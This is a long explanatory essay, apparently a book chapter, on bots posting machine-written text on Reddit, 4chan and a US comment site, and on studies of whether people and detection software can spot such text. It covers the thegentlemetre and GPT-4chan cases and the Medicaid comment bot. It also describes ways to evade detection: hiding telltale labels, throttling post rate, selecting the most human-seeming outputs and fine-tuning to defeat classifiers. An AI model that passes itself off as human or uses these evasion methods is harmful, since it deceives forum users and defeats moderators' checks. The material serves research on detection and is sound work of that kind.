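Nobody seems to have published the votes on all of thegentlemetre's comments. The press reported a score of 157 for one comment and "hundreds" for some others, but two accounts whose comments scored quite differently overall could both fit those figures.

Reddit starts every comment at one point, for the writer's own vote. Suppose an account has made 500 comments, of which 5 have 200 points each and the other 495 have stayed at 1, for a total of 1,495 points, or about 3 per comment. A second account has also made 500 comments, each with 3 points, for a total of 1,500. The first account is almost always ignored but occasionally writes something people like, while the second routinely writes comments people find tolerable. Their karma is practically the same, but a reporter who sorts their comments by score will find a striking story only in the first account.

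Sorting the bot's comments by votes is a form of selection, even though the operator apparently posted whatever the app returned. Picking the best of 500 comments is about nine bits of selection, far more than the two bits Porr would have used to choose among four versions of an article. Reddit's voters made the selection and reporters passed on the result, so people who read about the bot in the news saw much better writing than someone who came across one of its comments by chance. Gizmodo encouraged its readers to go through the hundreds of replies themselves and put their minds at ease.

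Speed also inflates the scores, because an answer posted within a minute of the question has the usual advantage of early comments. To separate this advantage from the quality of the text, one would have to compare these answers with other early answers in the same threads.

Researchers who later tried a stronger model were much less impressed. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) involved giving awards to Reddit users, and the team considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to go with each one. They found it extremely difficult to get varied comments that fitted the post and could believably have come from a person. The drafts tended to be generic, repetitive and insubstantial, and the team worried about how Reddit users would react.

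That is only one team's impression, based on judging drafts rather than testing them on readers. But it conflicts less with thegentlemetre's success than it seems to. The researchers needed nearly every comment to be good, because a bad one could annoy the community they were studying. The person behind thegentlemetre could post hundreds and leave readers to ignore the failures. If one comment in fifty succeeds, 500 comments produce ten successes, which is enough for a news story, and 490 comments that a careful researcher would not want to post.

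### Did nobody notice?

Gizmodo's reporter found that in many threads people talked to the bot, apparently without suspecting anything, but that in "plenty of other circumstances" users called it out. The Independent wrote that the bot had posted for more than a week before anyone realised what it was, and the Physics Forums thread opens with much the same claim, limited to most participants. Some users did suspect the bot, but it took more than a week for somebody to connect those suspicions to a particular program and get it switched off.

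On a forum as large as AskReddit, an account could easily be called a bot several times and still go unnoticed by most readers. If the account commented in 500 threads, and each thread had a 2% chance of a reader publicly calling it a bot, the chance of no accusations at all would be $0.98^{500}$, or about 1 in 24,000. There would be around ten accusations on average, but each would be in a different thread, where few readers of the other 490 or so would see it. LessWrong in 2019 was small enough that the same people kept running into GPT2 and discussing it with each other, while AskReddit's readers mostly came across thegentlemetre only once.

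A person who sees only one comment misses the best evidence that a bot wrote it, because the account's speed and its habit of writing six paragraphs show up only in its history. Someone who had never heard of the app could mistake even the stray "Phil. AI:" for a formatting accident. Winston, by contrast, read many of the comments together after somebody had pointed out how fast they came, and he knew what GPT-3's writing was like.

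Some of the AskReddit users who called thegentlemetre a bot may have meant it as an insult, without being good at spotting machines. Calling someone a bot is an old insult on forums, as dang, a moderator of Hacker News, pointed out in August 2020 while confirming that the site's ban on bots covered GPT-3 comments. Judging whether AskReddit's users could tell thegentlemetre's answers from a person's would also require knowing how often they accused human commenters in the same threads of being bots, which nobody seems to have counted.

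The sincere replies show that some users took the bot for a person, at a time when few people outside the technology press had heard of GPT-3. Reddit doesn't record who doubted a comment and moved on without replying, so it is unknown whether the bot fooled most of its readers or only a trusting minority.

The clues that exposed thegentlemetre came mostly from how its operator set it up, and a more careful person could have avoided them. One line of code can delete a label, and another can drop a paragraph or two at random. The pace was the easiest clue to fix. An account that answers one question every half-hour, sixteen hours a day, still posts 224 comments a week.

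## A model trained on 4chan's own posts

Ayfer could stop the AskReddit bot because its text came through his app. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher known for YouTube videos about AI papers, ran bots that no supplier could cut off, because he had his own copy of the model. He called it GPT-4chan, but it was not based on GPT-3. *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022) describes it as a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download.

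4chan is a forum where people post without accounts. Its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, has a reputation for racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories, and moderators remove very little there. Kilcher's training texts came from an archive of 134.5 million /pol/ posts from June 2016 to November 2019. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) had made the archive available to researchers, partly to help them build hate-speech detectors.

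Someone prompting GPT-3 could also have shown it some /pol/ posts to imitate, but the examples would have taken up room in the prompt that the thread needed. Fine-tuning taught GPT-J the board's slang, short posts and tone, which left the whole prompt free for the conversation. According to The Next Web, Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system so that the model could write replies as well as standalone posts. LessWrong's moderators had worried about this kind of fine-tuned model in 2020.

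GPT-3 wasn't a realistic option for this project. Its guardrails prevented people from building such a bot, as Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022).

Kilcher was pleased that GPT-4chan could talk coherently about events from long after the archive ended. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people in a thread about a news event usually mention what happened, so the news is in the prompt and the model only has to react in the board's usual style.

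### Ten bots and 30,000 posts

Kilcher began with one bot, which appeared to post from the Seychelles. Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked* reports that it made about 1,500 posts in its first 24 hours, roughly one a minute. For the next 24 hours he ran nine more bots alongside it. By his count, the ten made over 15,000 posts in that time, more than 10% of all posts on /pol/ that day. That share is plausible, since The Next Web reports around 150,000 posts a day on the board.

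After 48 hours many users had recognised the first bot, and Kilcher turned it off. He then modified the system and ran it for one more day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) gives the bots' share as 10% over two days rather than one, which is consistent if the bots kept up their pace.

The bots posted automatically, so human selection did not improve their text as it may have improved Porr's articles.

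### How users noticed the bot from the Seychelles

A suspicious reader on Reddit can look through an account's history, as Philip Winston did with thegentlemetre, but /pol/ has no accounts. It gives each poster an ID that lasts for only one thread, and it shows a country flag beside each post, normally based on the poster's internet address. The Seychelles is so small that readers who kept seeing its flag in different threads could guess that the posts came from the same poster. They started calling the poster "seychelles anon" ("anon" is 4chan's word for an anonymous user).

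The same bot would have been much harder to track under an American flag. About half the posts in the archive come from the United States, some 57,000 on an average day, so another 1,500 would hardly have stood out.

Users first became suspicious because the poster was so prolific. They opened threads about who it was, and their theories included a bot, a government agent and a team of people. One user argued that the posts didn't "add up to a single anon". That was good reasoning, but it was as consistent with a team as with a program, and /pol/ users have long feared infiltration by federal agents. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, notes that anonymity made it hard for users to tell the bots from the agents they imagined.

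Other users defended the poster as human, and one pointed out that it had mentioned its wife. That remark is evidence of a person only if people make it more often than bots do. GPT-4chan had trained on millions of posts by people who sometimes mention their wives, so it would mention a wife about as often as they do.

The bot's occasional blank posts were the best clue that it wasn't human. In the archive, 2.3% of posts have no text. On 4chan these are normally pictures posted without a comment, but the archive leaves out the pictures, so the model learned to produce blank posts occasionally. The bot couldn't attach pictures, so these posts had no content. If the ten bots produced them at the archive's rate, they left about 345 in a single day.

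Users were still accusing each other of being bots days after Kilcher had shut his down, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. One wrote, "I'm not even sure I'm not a bot anymore." Nobody seems to have counted these accusations. While the bots wrote a tenth of the posts, a user who accused the writers of random posts would have been right about one time in ten. After the shutdown, any accusations the bots had prompted were probably aimed at people.

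The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, observed that the users never mentioned language models, even after they had decided that the poster was a bot. This may explain why some thought it answered too well to be one, since people who expect a bot to repeat stock phrases will take a relevant reply as proof that a human wrote it. Users of /pol/ would be less naive about AI now. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) found in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* that by 2024 they were making AI-generated images and trading tips on the tools.

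### Passing on a board like /pol/

Many /pol/ users took Kilcher's bots for humans for a time. Some argued that the Seychelles poster was human, which is better evidence than users saying nothing. The bot lasted about two days, compared with over a week for thegentlemetre on AskReddit, but it probably lasted for more posts. It wrote perhaps 3,000 in that time, while thegentlemetre wrote hundreds in total.

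The other nine bots did better still. Kilcher said most users noticed only the one from the Seychelles, which suggests the others posted under different flags. If each bot wrote about as much as the first, the nine put some 13,500 posts on the board in a day without most people realising. But this again relies on users not having said they noticed the bots, and on the word of the person who ran them. It is also weak evidence about the quality of the text, because the nine used the same model as the bot that users caught and differed in how easily a reader could connect one post with the next.

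/pol/ receives 150,000 posts a day, or about 100 a minute, and people write plenty of strange ones, so few readers will stop over another. Kilcher told The Verge, in *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*, that the bot made "somewhat incoherent statements" about itself. On /pol/, a poster who contradicts himself might be joking, lying or trying to annoy people, and regulars are used to all three.

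Much simpler programs have reportedly passed as human in similar conditions. Replying to Kilcher's announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, on a Reddit forum about machine learning, a commenter remembered a bot on the chat network EFnet. The bot picked a rare word from someone's message, searched old chat logs for another message containing that word, and posted that message as a reply. The commenter said that dozens of people had believed it was a person. The bot used no machine learning, so if the story is right, fooling people in a fast, anonymous chat is an easy test for a language model.

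GPT-4chan showed that a fairly small model, fine-tuned by one person, could write a tenth of a busy board's posts and mostly blend in. It did not show that such a model could keep a consistent identity on a forum where people have names and remember each other. The bots also didn't have to earn votes, because 4chan has none.

Kilcher might have produced stronger evidence. According to The Gradient, he first planned to write a paper about the bots as a sort of Turing test, but dropped the idea. He logged the bots' exchanges with users and offered the logs to researchers, who could check how often people replied to a bot as if it were a person, and whether they accused the bots of being bots more often than they accused human users.

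### Consent, harm and Kilcher's replies

Kilcher published a video about the project on 3 June 2022 and released the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Cramer opened a discussion there called *Decision to Post*. She could understand training and testing the model, but not letting it make over 30,000 posts "on its own and unfiltered", and she held Kilcher responsible for their content.

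Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent and without any oversight. Many of them were probably teenagers, and she thought no ethics board would have approved exposing them to such material on a site with known risks of radicalisation. He worked outside any institution, so he had no ethics board to ask.

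Kilcher replied that he wasn't an academic. "I'm a YouTuber and this is a prank and light-hearted trolling," he told Vice. The abandoned paper weakens this defence a little, but it was already weak. Consent rules exist to protect the people being deceived, and the users of /pol/ were in the same position whether Kilcher was making a paper or a video. Working at a university doesn't settle whether such an experiment is acceptable either, as the later dispute over r/changemyview showed.

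Kilcher had a better case on harm. He argued that users expect both bots and very bad language on /pol/, that his bots' posts were milder than most of what people post there, and that more text in the same style hardly changed anyone's experience. He repeatedly asked critics for a concrete example of harm GPT-4chan had caused that someone couldn't have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

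Nobody gave him an example of harm, and probably nobody could have. 4chan deletes its threads a week after archiving them, and its posters are anonymous, so a researcher could hardly trace a teenager whom the bots had influenced. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, thought that asking for an example missed the point because the harm was so foreseeable. Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, argued that the bots had reinforced the board's opinions and might have pushed somebody over the edge. This is possible, though 30,000 posts in a few days are a small addition to a board that receives about a million a week.

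It is also uncertain how abusive the bots' posts were. Cramer prompted the model with harmless tweets four times, got offensive results three times, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, but four trials are far too few to support that estimate. Papasavva and colleagues ran the archive through Google's software for rating toxicity, and 37% of the posts scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the bots matched the archive, about 11,000 of their posts would score that high. The number would be lower if the bots' posts were unusually mild, as Kilcher claims, and his logs could settle the question.

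The clearest effect on users, which Kilcher himself described with some satisfaction, was that they went on discussing the bots and suspecting each other. This may seem a minor harm on a board already full of suspicion, but it contradicts his argument that the bots changed nothing.

Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more concerned with what others might do. Michel pointed out that one person had posted 30,000 comments in a few days, and asked people to imagine a hundred people working together. Kilcher answered that GPT-4chan was unsuitable for organised campaigns because it was hard to make it say anything targeted. His answer addresses the risk of smear campaigns more than the burden on moderators, who would still have to delete the posts.

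### Releasing the model

Kilcher did not release the posting program, which he called the hard part of the engineering. Critics replied that by publishing the model, he had still done much of the work for anyone who wanted to build a similar bot. Oakden-Rayner proposed that researchers register and describe their plans before getting access, as they do for some medical data.

Kilcher's main argument for GPT-4chan's research value was that it scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The Gradient explained why this means little. On the multiple-choice version, all these models do worse than random guessing because they have learned the misconceptions. If random guessing gets 25% right and a model full of popular errors gets 15%, training that makes the model forget some of the errors will move it towards 25% without teaching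 it anything true. On the version with written answers, a true but irrelevant reply counts as truthful, so a model that gives off-topic answers can score well. Vee nevertheless considered the result a legitimate contribution because it exposed a poor test.

Hugging Face at first kept the model available for its research value, then restricted access as the criticism grew. People had downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the company disabled it. In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion that Kilcher started to get it restored, Hugging Face's staff told him that they would block it indefinitely because they had found no way to limit it to research. They also acknowledged that he had contacted them weeks before the release and that they should have asked him to wait. By then other people had posted copies elsewhere.

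On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment, which 360 people had signed by 5 July. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reported that the signatories included the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signers conceded that AI researchers had not yet agreed on rules for deploying language models, but called Kilcher's conduct clearly irresponsible. Vee wondered how effective such rules could be, since the model, the archive and the instructions were freely available.

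Kilcher told The Verge that his main criticism of himself was that he had started the project at all, because he could have spent the time on something equally influential and better for the community. Somebody else has since released two larger models fine-tuned on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023. The announcement, *GPT4chan Series Release*, recommends 4chan as a source of coherent replies and nice topics, and notes that the training data excludes /pol/.

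## Blind tests of whether people and software can tell

Most people who read GPT-4chan's posts or thegentlemetre's answers left no record of whether they suspected a machine. In a blind test, every reader must give a verdict, and the researchers know which texts came from a model, so they can count the mistakes. The results are meaningful only when compared with chance, the score expected from guessing. Chance is 50% with two possible answers and 20% when readers must find the one human text among five.

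### Comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

In October 2019, a US government website was collecting public comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Max Weiss fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on earlier public comments and wrote a program to submit its output, as he describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019). Over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 the site received. Weiss then withdrew them. According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the site blocked one of the internet addresses he was using, but the others kept working.

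Earlier fake comments were easier to trace. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on internet regulation, and about 17 million of them came from twenty campaigns that reused the same text. Their programs swapped synonyms in and out of a template. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ versions, which look different individually, but comparing many of them reveals the template. GPT-2 doesn't use a template, so this kind of comparison fails.

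Weiss also surveyed 108 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. After practising on more obvious examples and passing a test, they judged 26 comments and were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

GPT-2 had done much worse on LessWrong that April, where readers soon noticed that the GPT2 account contradicted itself. The consultation was an easier place to pass because a comment there doesn't have to answer anybody. The model only had to write a short text about one subject. Many of the generated comments also mentioned relevant but invented personal experience. US agencies have to consider every relevant comment, and an official can't easily check whether the writer ever had Medicaid.

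Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs. A year later, the person behind thegentlemetre got round one.

### GPT-3 against journalists and a philosopher

In the news test by Brown and colleagues, people were right 52% of the time (margin of error 49% to 54%) when judging whether an article was written by a person or by the full GPT-3. They were right 86% of the time when the model was a deliberately bad one. The articles averaged 200 words.

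Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether people could tell human writing from GPT-2 and GPT-3 output across several kinds of text. People were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

Readers can score 50% overall while strongly favouring one answer. In the GPT-3 tests, two thirds of the verdicts were "human", although only half the texts were. Someone who can't tell the difference but says "human" two times out of three will be right about 67% of the human texts and 33% of the machine ones, which averages out at 50%. These readers favoured "human" even though they knew from the question that a machine might be the author. Forum readers, who aren't asked whether a machine wrote a comment, are probably even more likely to assume that a person did.

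The test with the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave readers a better chance, because some of them knew his work well. In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of Dennett's writings, with his permission. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes the experiment. Dennett wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of ten questions on subjects such as consciousness and free will, and the model answered the same questions.

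According to Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, the team used the model's first four answers that were long enough and didn't contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", rather than picking the best ones. These criteria ruled out about a third of the model's answers. Readers then had to find Dennett's answer among the five.

A score with a chance level of 20% is hard to compare with the 52% from the news test. A rough way to convert between them is to assume that a reader recognises the human text a share $k$ of the time and guesses otherwise. The score is then $k + (1-k)/5$ with five options and $k + (1-k)/2$ with two.

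| Readers | Number | Found Dennett's answer (chance 20%) | Rough equivalent with two options (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online participants | 98 | 24% | 53% |
| Readers of the blog | 302 | 48% | 68% |
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 69% |

The paid participants did about as well as Brown and colleagues' readers. The 25 experts did much better, but they fell short of the 80% or more that Schwitzgebel and Strasser had expected, and none got all ten questions right. On whether a robot could have beliefs, only five chose Dennett's answer, which ended with a joke that the best way to make one is still to "have a baby". Eleven chose an answer by GPT-3 that mentioned the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks, whom Dennett often cites.

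Readers of the blog disagreed about whether Dennett's jokes suggested a human or a machine. In his answer on free will, he remarks that anyone who didn't mind losing the ability to weigh reasons would have to be institutionalised. One commenter thought this was a typical GPT-3 abrupt change of topic. Others picked Dennett's answers because they thought such turns were too clever for a machine.

Another commenter suggested that if an expert had hand-picked the best quarter of the model's answers, the other experts might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their scores would probably have fallen, but doubted it would be by that much. This matters for forums, where it is ordinary for a person to pick the best of four outputs.

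In a more recent test, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. The participants could not reliably tell the output of six newer models from human writing, even when the model had only seven billion parameters. People who reported expertise in the subject again judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), while political orientation made no clear difference. The researchers also found that accuracy dropped after about 30 judgments, but the average participant made only 2.2, so at most 43 of the 1,054 can have reached 30.

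### Clues that mislead readers

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, investigated why people do so badly. Across six experiments they showed 4,600 people a total of 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind people write on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. Some came from real sites, and GPT-2 or GPT-3 wrote the rest. In the three main experiments people were right 50% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each judgment whether they were right.

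Still, the participants agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing, which suggests that many were relying on the same misleading clues. To find these clues, the researchers identified which features made people call a text machine-written and, separately, which features the machine-written texts actually had.

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was in fact more common in |
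|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | a machine | machine texts |
| Repetition | a machine | machine texts |
| Conversational words | a person | human texts |
| Grammar mistakes | a machine | human texts |
| Long words | a machine | human texts |
| Rare pairs of words | a machine | human texts |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | a person | machine texts |
| First-person words | a person | neither |
| Words about family | a person | neither |
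| Talk about the past | a person | neither |

An invented life story is full of the features in the last three rows. In its answer about suicidal thoughts, thegentlemetre wrote in the first person, looked back on the past and gave much of the credit to its parents. On /pol/, a user argued that the poster from the Seychelles must be human because it mentioned its wife.

Nonsense and repetition were good clues that a text was machine-written, and people could spot them. A separate group of people marked texts as nonsensical or repetitive. A rule that called a text machine-written if at least a third of the people marking it found either fault was right 58.8% of the time. Participants who judged authorship directly were right 51.7% of the time, probably because they mixed these clues with worse ones.

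In the last three experiments, the researchers trained software to predict which texts people would take for human and used it to select generated profiles. People judged the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. The method resembles a LessWrong joke about posting the least GPT-like of 50 replies.

Readers can learn to detect machine-written text better, at least from weaker models. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), gave university students ten-sentence passages that began with human writing and usually switched to a model's, most often GPT-2's. The students saw one sentence at a time and tried to identify where the switch came. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. One group received a detailed guide to the mistakes models make, and course credit that depended on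 their scores. That group improved with practice, while students who got credit just for taking part did not.

Recipes were the easiest texts to judge, because students could check each step against the ingredients. A step that mixes in cream is suspicious if cream isn't on the list. A forum thread sometimes allows the same check, as when the owner of a tumble dryer turns out to live in a student room, but the check works only if the model makes such mistakes. Clark and colleagues also trained their participants, and Dugan and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%.

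### Reddit threads written by models

In the closest blind test of GPT-3 on forum discussions, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2022) had the model write conversations in the style of Reddit. People identified the generated ones 59% of the time. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) criticize the test in *The Collective Turing Test* because its human conversations came from paid workers asked to write like Reddit users, which meant participants were choosing between two imitations.

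Bouleimen and colleagues took real Reddit threads from December 2023 and had a model write new text for every comment. They kept the structure of each thread, including who replied to whom and roughly how long each comment was. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download. Participants saw the real and generated threads side by side, with the same usernames and profile pictures, and had to pick the human one. After the researchers dropped people who failed attention checks, 203 participants and 1,205 verdicts remained.

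Participants told the generated thread from the human one 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were right more often with GPT-4o (66%) than with Llama (56%). Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o sounds too polished for Reddit because OpenAI tuned it to be a reliable, safe assistant. Their prompt asked the models to act like Reddit users but gave them no examples or personality to play.

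The researchers note that 39% is above the 30% error rate traditionally required to pass the Turing test. That comparison is loose because Turing imagined a judge who could ask questions. A better yardstick is 50%, the error rate readers would have if the generated threads were perfect imitations. Llama's threads came close, at 44%.

Longer threads did not consistently make bots easier to spot, even though they might give a bot more chances to slip up. Participants saw between 1 and 16 comments, and they did significantly better than with a single comment only when they saw 8. With 16 they were close to guessing, perhaps because they had stopped reading carefully.

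The researchers then asked participants how they had recognised the machine comments, and analysed the replies of the 58 people who got at least 80% right. Most mentioned style, such as excessive politeness or a lack of sarcasm. About half mentioned content, saying for example that the commenters agreed with each other too much, over-explained or had no personal stories. Some thought the machine comments were longer, although the models had been prompted to write the same number of words. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models put less information into comments of equal length.

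These 58 people may not have been especially perceptive. Each participant gave about six verdicts, so scoring 80% meant getting at least five of the six right. Someone who is right 61% of the time has a 25% chance of doing that, so about 51 of 203 equally skilled people would have reached 80% by luck. The 58 people's explanations are probably no better than anyone else's, and Jakesch and colleagues' results are a reason not to take such explanations at face value.

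### How software can catch what readers miss

A text can fool most of its readers and still be easy for software to classify. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics. Each prompt described a particular user for the model to imitate. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated messages and tested it on messages not used in training. Its accuracy never fell below 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

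*ChatGPT as a commenter to the news* (2023) found a similar result for comments under news articles. Its classifiers got an F1 score of at least 89.2% on comments by GPT-3.5. F1 combines the share of machine comments that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score was lowest for an article about Dutch Covid rules, the only one from before the model's training data ended. Perhaps models imitate people better on subjects they have read about, but a single article can't establish that.

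Software does better than readers partly because it can combine many weak clues. A reader who goes with the majority of three unrelated clues, each right 60% of the time, will be right about 65% of the time. If one of the three is misleading, like contractions in the profiles, and is right only 40% of the time, the reader's score falls to 55%. A program that takes a majority vote of 25 unrelated clues, each right 60% of the time, will be right about 85% of the time. Real clues overlap, so the gain from adding more is smaller than this.

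The program also learns from thousands of labelled examples whether each clue suggests a person or a model, while readers have to rely on intuition. Many of the clues are also hard to notice. In Pagan and colleagues' data, average word length and toxicity were among the clues that separated the models from people, and few readers could tell whether a comment's words average 4.3 letters or 4.7.

The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Showing the model ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. They also had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that a second program rated most likely to pass as human, which usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. With all three changes, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of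 the time.

The replies that were hardest to detect were also less similar to what the real user had written. On Reddit, a similarity score based on meaning fell from 0.25 to 0.19. Low similarity doesn't make a reply bad, since two people answering the same post will also write different things.

### What fine-tuning changes

Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on output from the same models they tested it on. A forum's moderators usually don't know which model a bot uses, and if the operator has fine-tuned it privately, they can't get samples of its output to train a classifier on.

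Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detection software on X posts about eleven contentious subjects, such as Brexit and abortion. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 unrelated posts by people. Fine-tuning each model in the study cost between 3 cents and 26 dollars and took at most three hours. They then tested the software on posts by the ordinary GPT-4o and on posts by the fine-tuned version. In each test, half the posts were by people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

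| Who or what judged the posts | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People on Mechanical Turk | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| A classifier with training examples from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |

For the figures on people, the researchers recruited 250 participants and left out answers that were probably unreliable. The classifier in the last row had the best possible conditions, which a forum will rarely have. When Dawkins and colleagues trained it on ordinary GPT-4o posts and tested it on posts from the fine-tuned version, it was right 50.5% of the time. An older OpenAI detector scored only 38% on ordinary GPT-4o posts, which is worse than random guessing.

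The ordinary model's posts were easy to classify because they were longer than human ones and nearly always had more emojis. Fine-tuning removed almost all of both differences. In the illustration with 25 clues, this is like reducing each clue's accuracy from 60% to 53%, which lowers the majority vote's accuracy from 85% to about 62% even though the program uses the same clues. Readers' accuracy falls less because it was lower to begin with.

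Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, found that fine-tuning made a model's replies harder for software to tell from people's in both German and English. They gave Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model, three of a user's earlier replies on X and had it write the next one, with and without fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Software then sorted 1,000 cases per language into human replies, replies by the ordinary model and replies by the fine-tuned one. Guessing would give an F1 of about 33%. The best method scored 80% in English and 83% in German on the ordinary model's replies, but only 64% and 69% on the fine-tuned model's. On the ordinary model's English replies, just counting which words appeared scored 78%, nearly as high as the best method.

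Pagan and colleagues seem to contradict this, as they found that fine-tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made replies easier to detect. The type of model probably explains most of the difference. Developers give chat models extra training to follow instructions politely, which leaves a recognisable style that fine-tuning on forum posts can remove. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned only chat models, and chat models also tended to benefit in Pagan and colleagues' study. The models that fine-tuning often made easier to detect had never had the extra training and already wrote more like people. The original GPT-3 of 2020 hadn't had it either, so a classifier's success against ChatGPT's style is weak evidence of how well it would have detected thegentlemetre.

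### From 85% in a test to 30% on a forum

In all these experiments, machines wrote a large share of the texts, typically half. On most forums the share is smaller, so many of the comments a detector flags will be human, as with the proposal to have GPT moderate LessWrong. A detector that flags 80% of machine comments and 10% of human ones would be right 85% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each, the same as the lowest score in Pagan and colleagues' first round.

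Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. On a forum with 1,000 comments a day, 50 of them machine-written, it would flag 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 human comments. Only 40 of the 135 flagged comments, or about 30%, would be machine-written. If machines wrote just 1% of the comments, the figure would be 8 out of 107. A moderator who acted on every flag would mostly be deleting people's comments or falsely accusing their authors.

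Moderators can do better by checking several comments from the same account. The detector is eight times as likely to flag a machine comment as a human one, so each flag multiplies the odds that the account is a bot by eight. If 5% of accounts are bots, the odds start at 1 to 19. If the detector flags all three of an account's comments, the odds rise to 512 to 19, a 96% probability that the account is a bot.

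The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A person who writes formally, perhaps because English is their second language, may set it off every time. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors can wrongly flag some groups more than others, and recommend treating a detector's result as one piece of evidence among several.

### What a real thread adds

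Participants in blind tests know that they are looking for machine-written text. Bouleimen and colleagues told theirs that one of the two threads in every pair was generated, so they only had to decide which. A Reddit user reading a single thread has no second one to compare it with. Readers who identify the generated thread 61% of the time when forced to choose would probably suspect far fewer comments unprompted.

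Forum readers also have information that these tests remove. Philip Winston traced thegentlemetre through its speed and its long list of similar answers, and an experiment that shows one text at a time under an invented username would hide both. Dawkins and colleagues make the same point about detectors, which in their study were given only the text, not how often an account posts or which other accounts it acts with.

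Bouleimen and colleagues' threads also differ from most forum cases because a model wrote every comment, which let participants notice that everyone agreed. This agreement would be much less noticeable with a single bot among human commenters, since the people would still be arguing.

None of the experiments let readers converse with a model. Münker and colleagues generated only single replies. Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants to comment under each post so that they would read as Reddit users do, but no model answered. Schwitzgebel stressed this limitation of his own test ("This is not a Turing test!") and had no doubt that the experts would soon have identified GPT-3 in a longer conversation. In the dryer thread, for example, someone could ask which model of dryer it is, and then why the comment contradicts that model's manual.

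GPT-3 might well have failed such questioning in 2022. These studies don't show how GPT-4o or its successors would do, and forum readers who suspect nothing have little reason to question a commenter this way. Researchers who ran bots on r/changemyview reported that no user had noticed, even though users replied to the bots.

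## The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a forum where people ask strangers to argue with them. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team with ties to the University of Zurich posted machine-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The team left its members' names off its write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, and the forum's moderators also kept them private. The paper's main result is that the bots changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did.

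### The forum and its delta

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Somebody posts an opinion, and other people try to argue them out of it. Every direct reply has to challenge or question at least part of the opinion. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster answers it with the symbol ∆, a "delta", and the forum keeps a leaderboard of the members who have earned the most.

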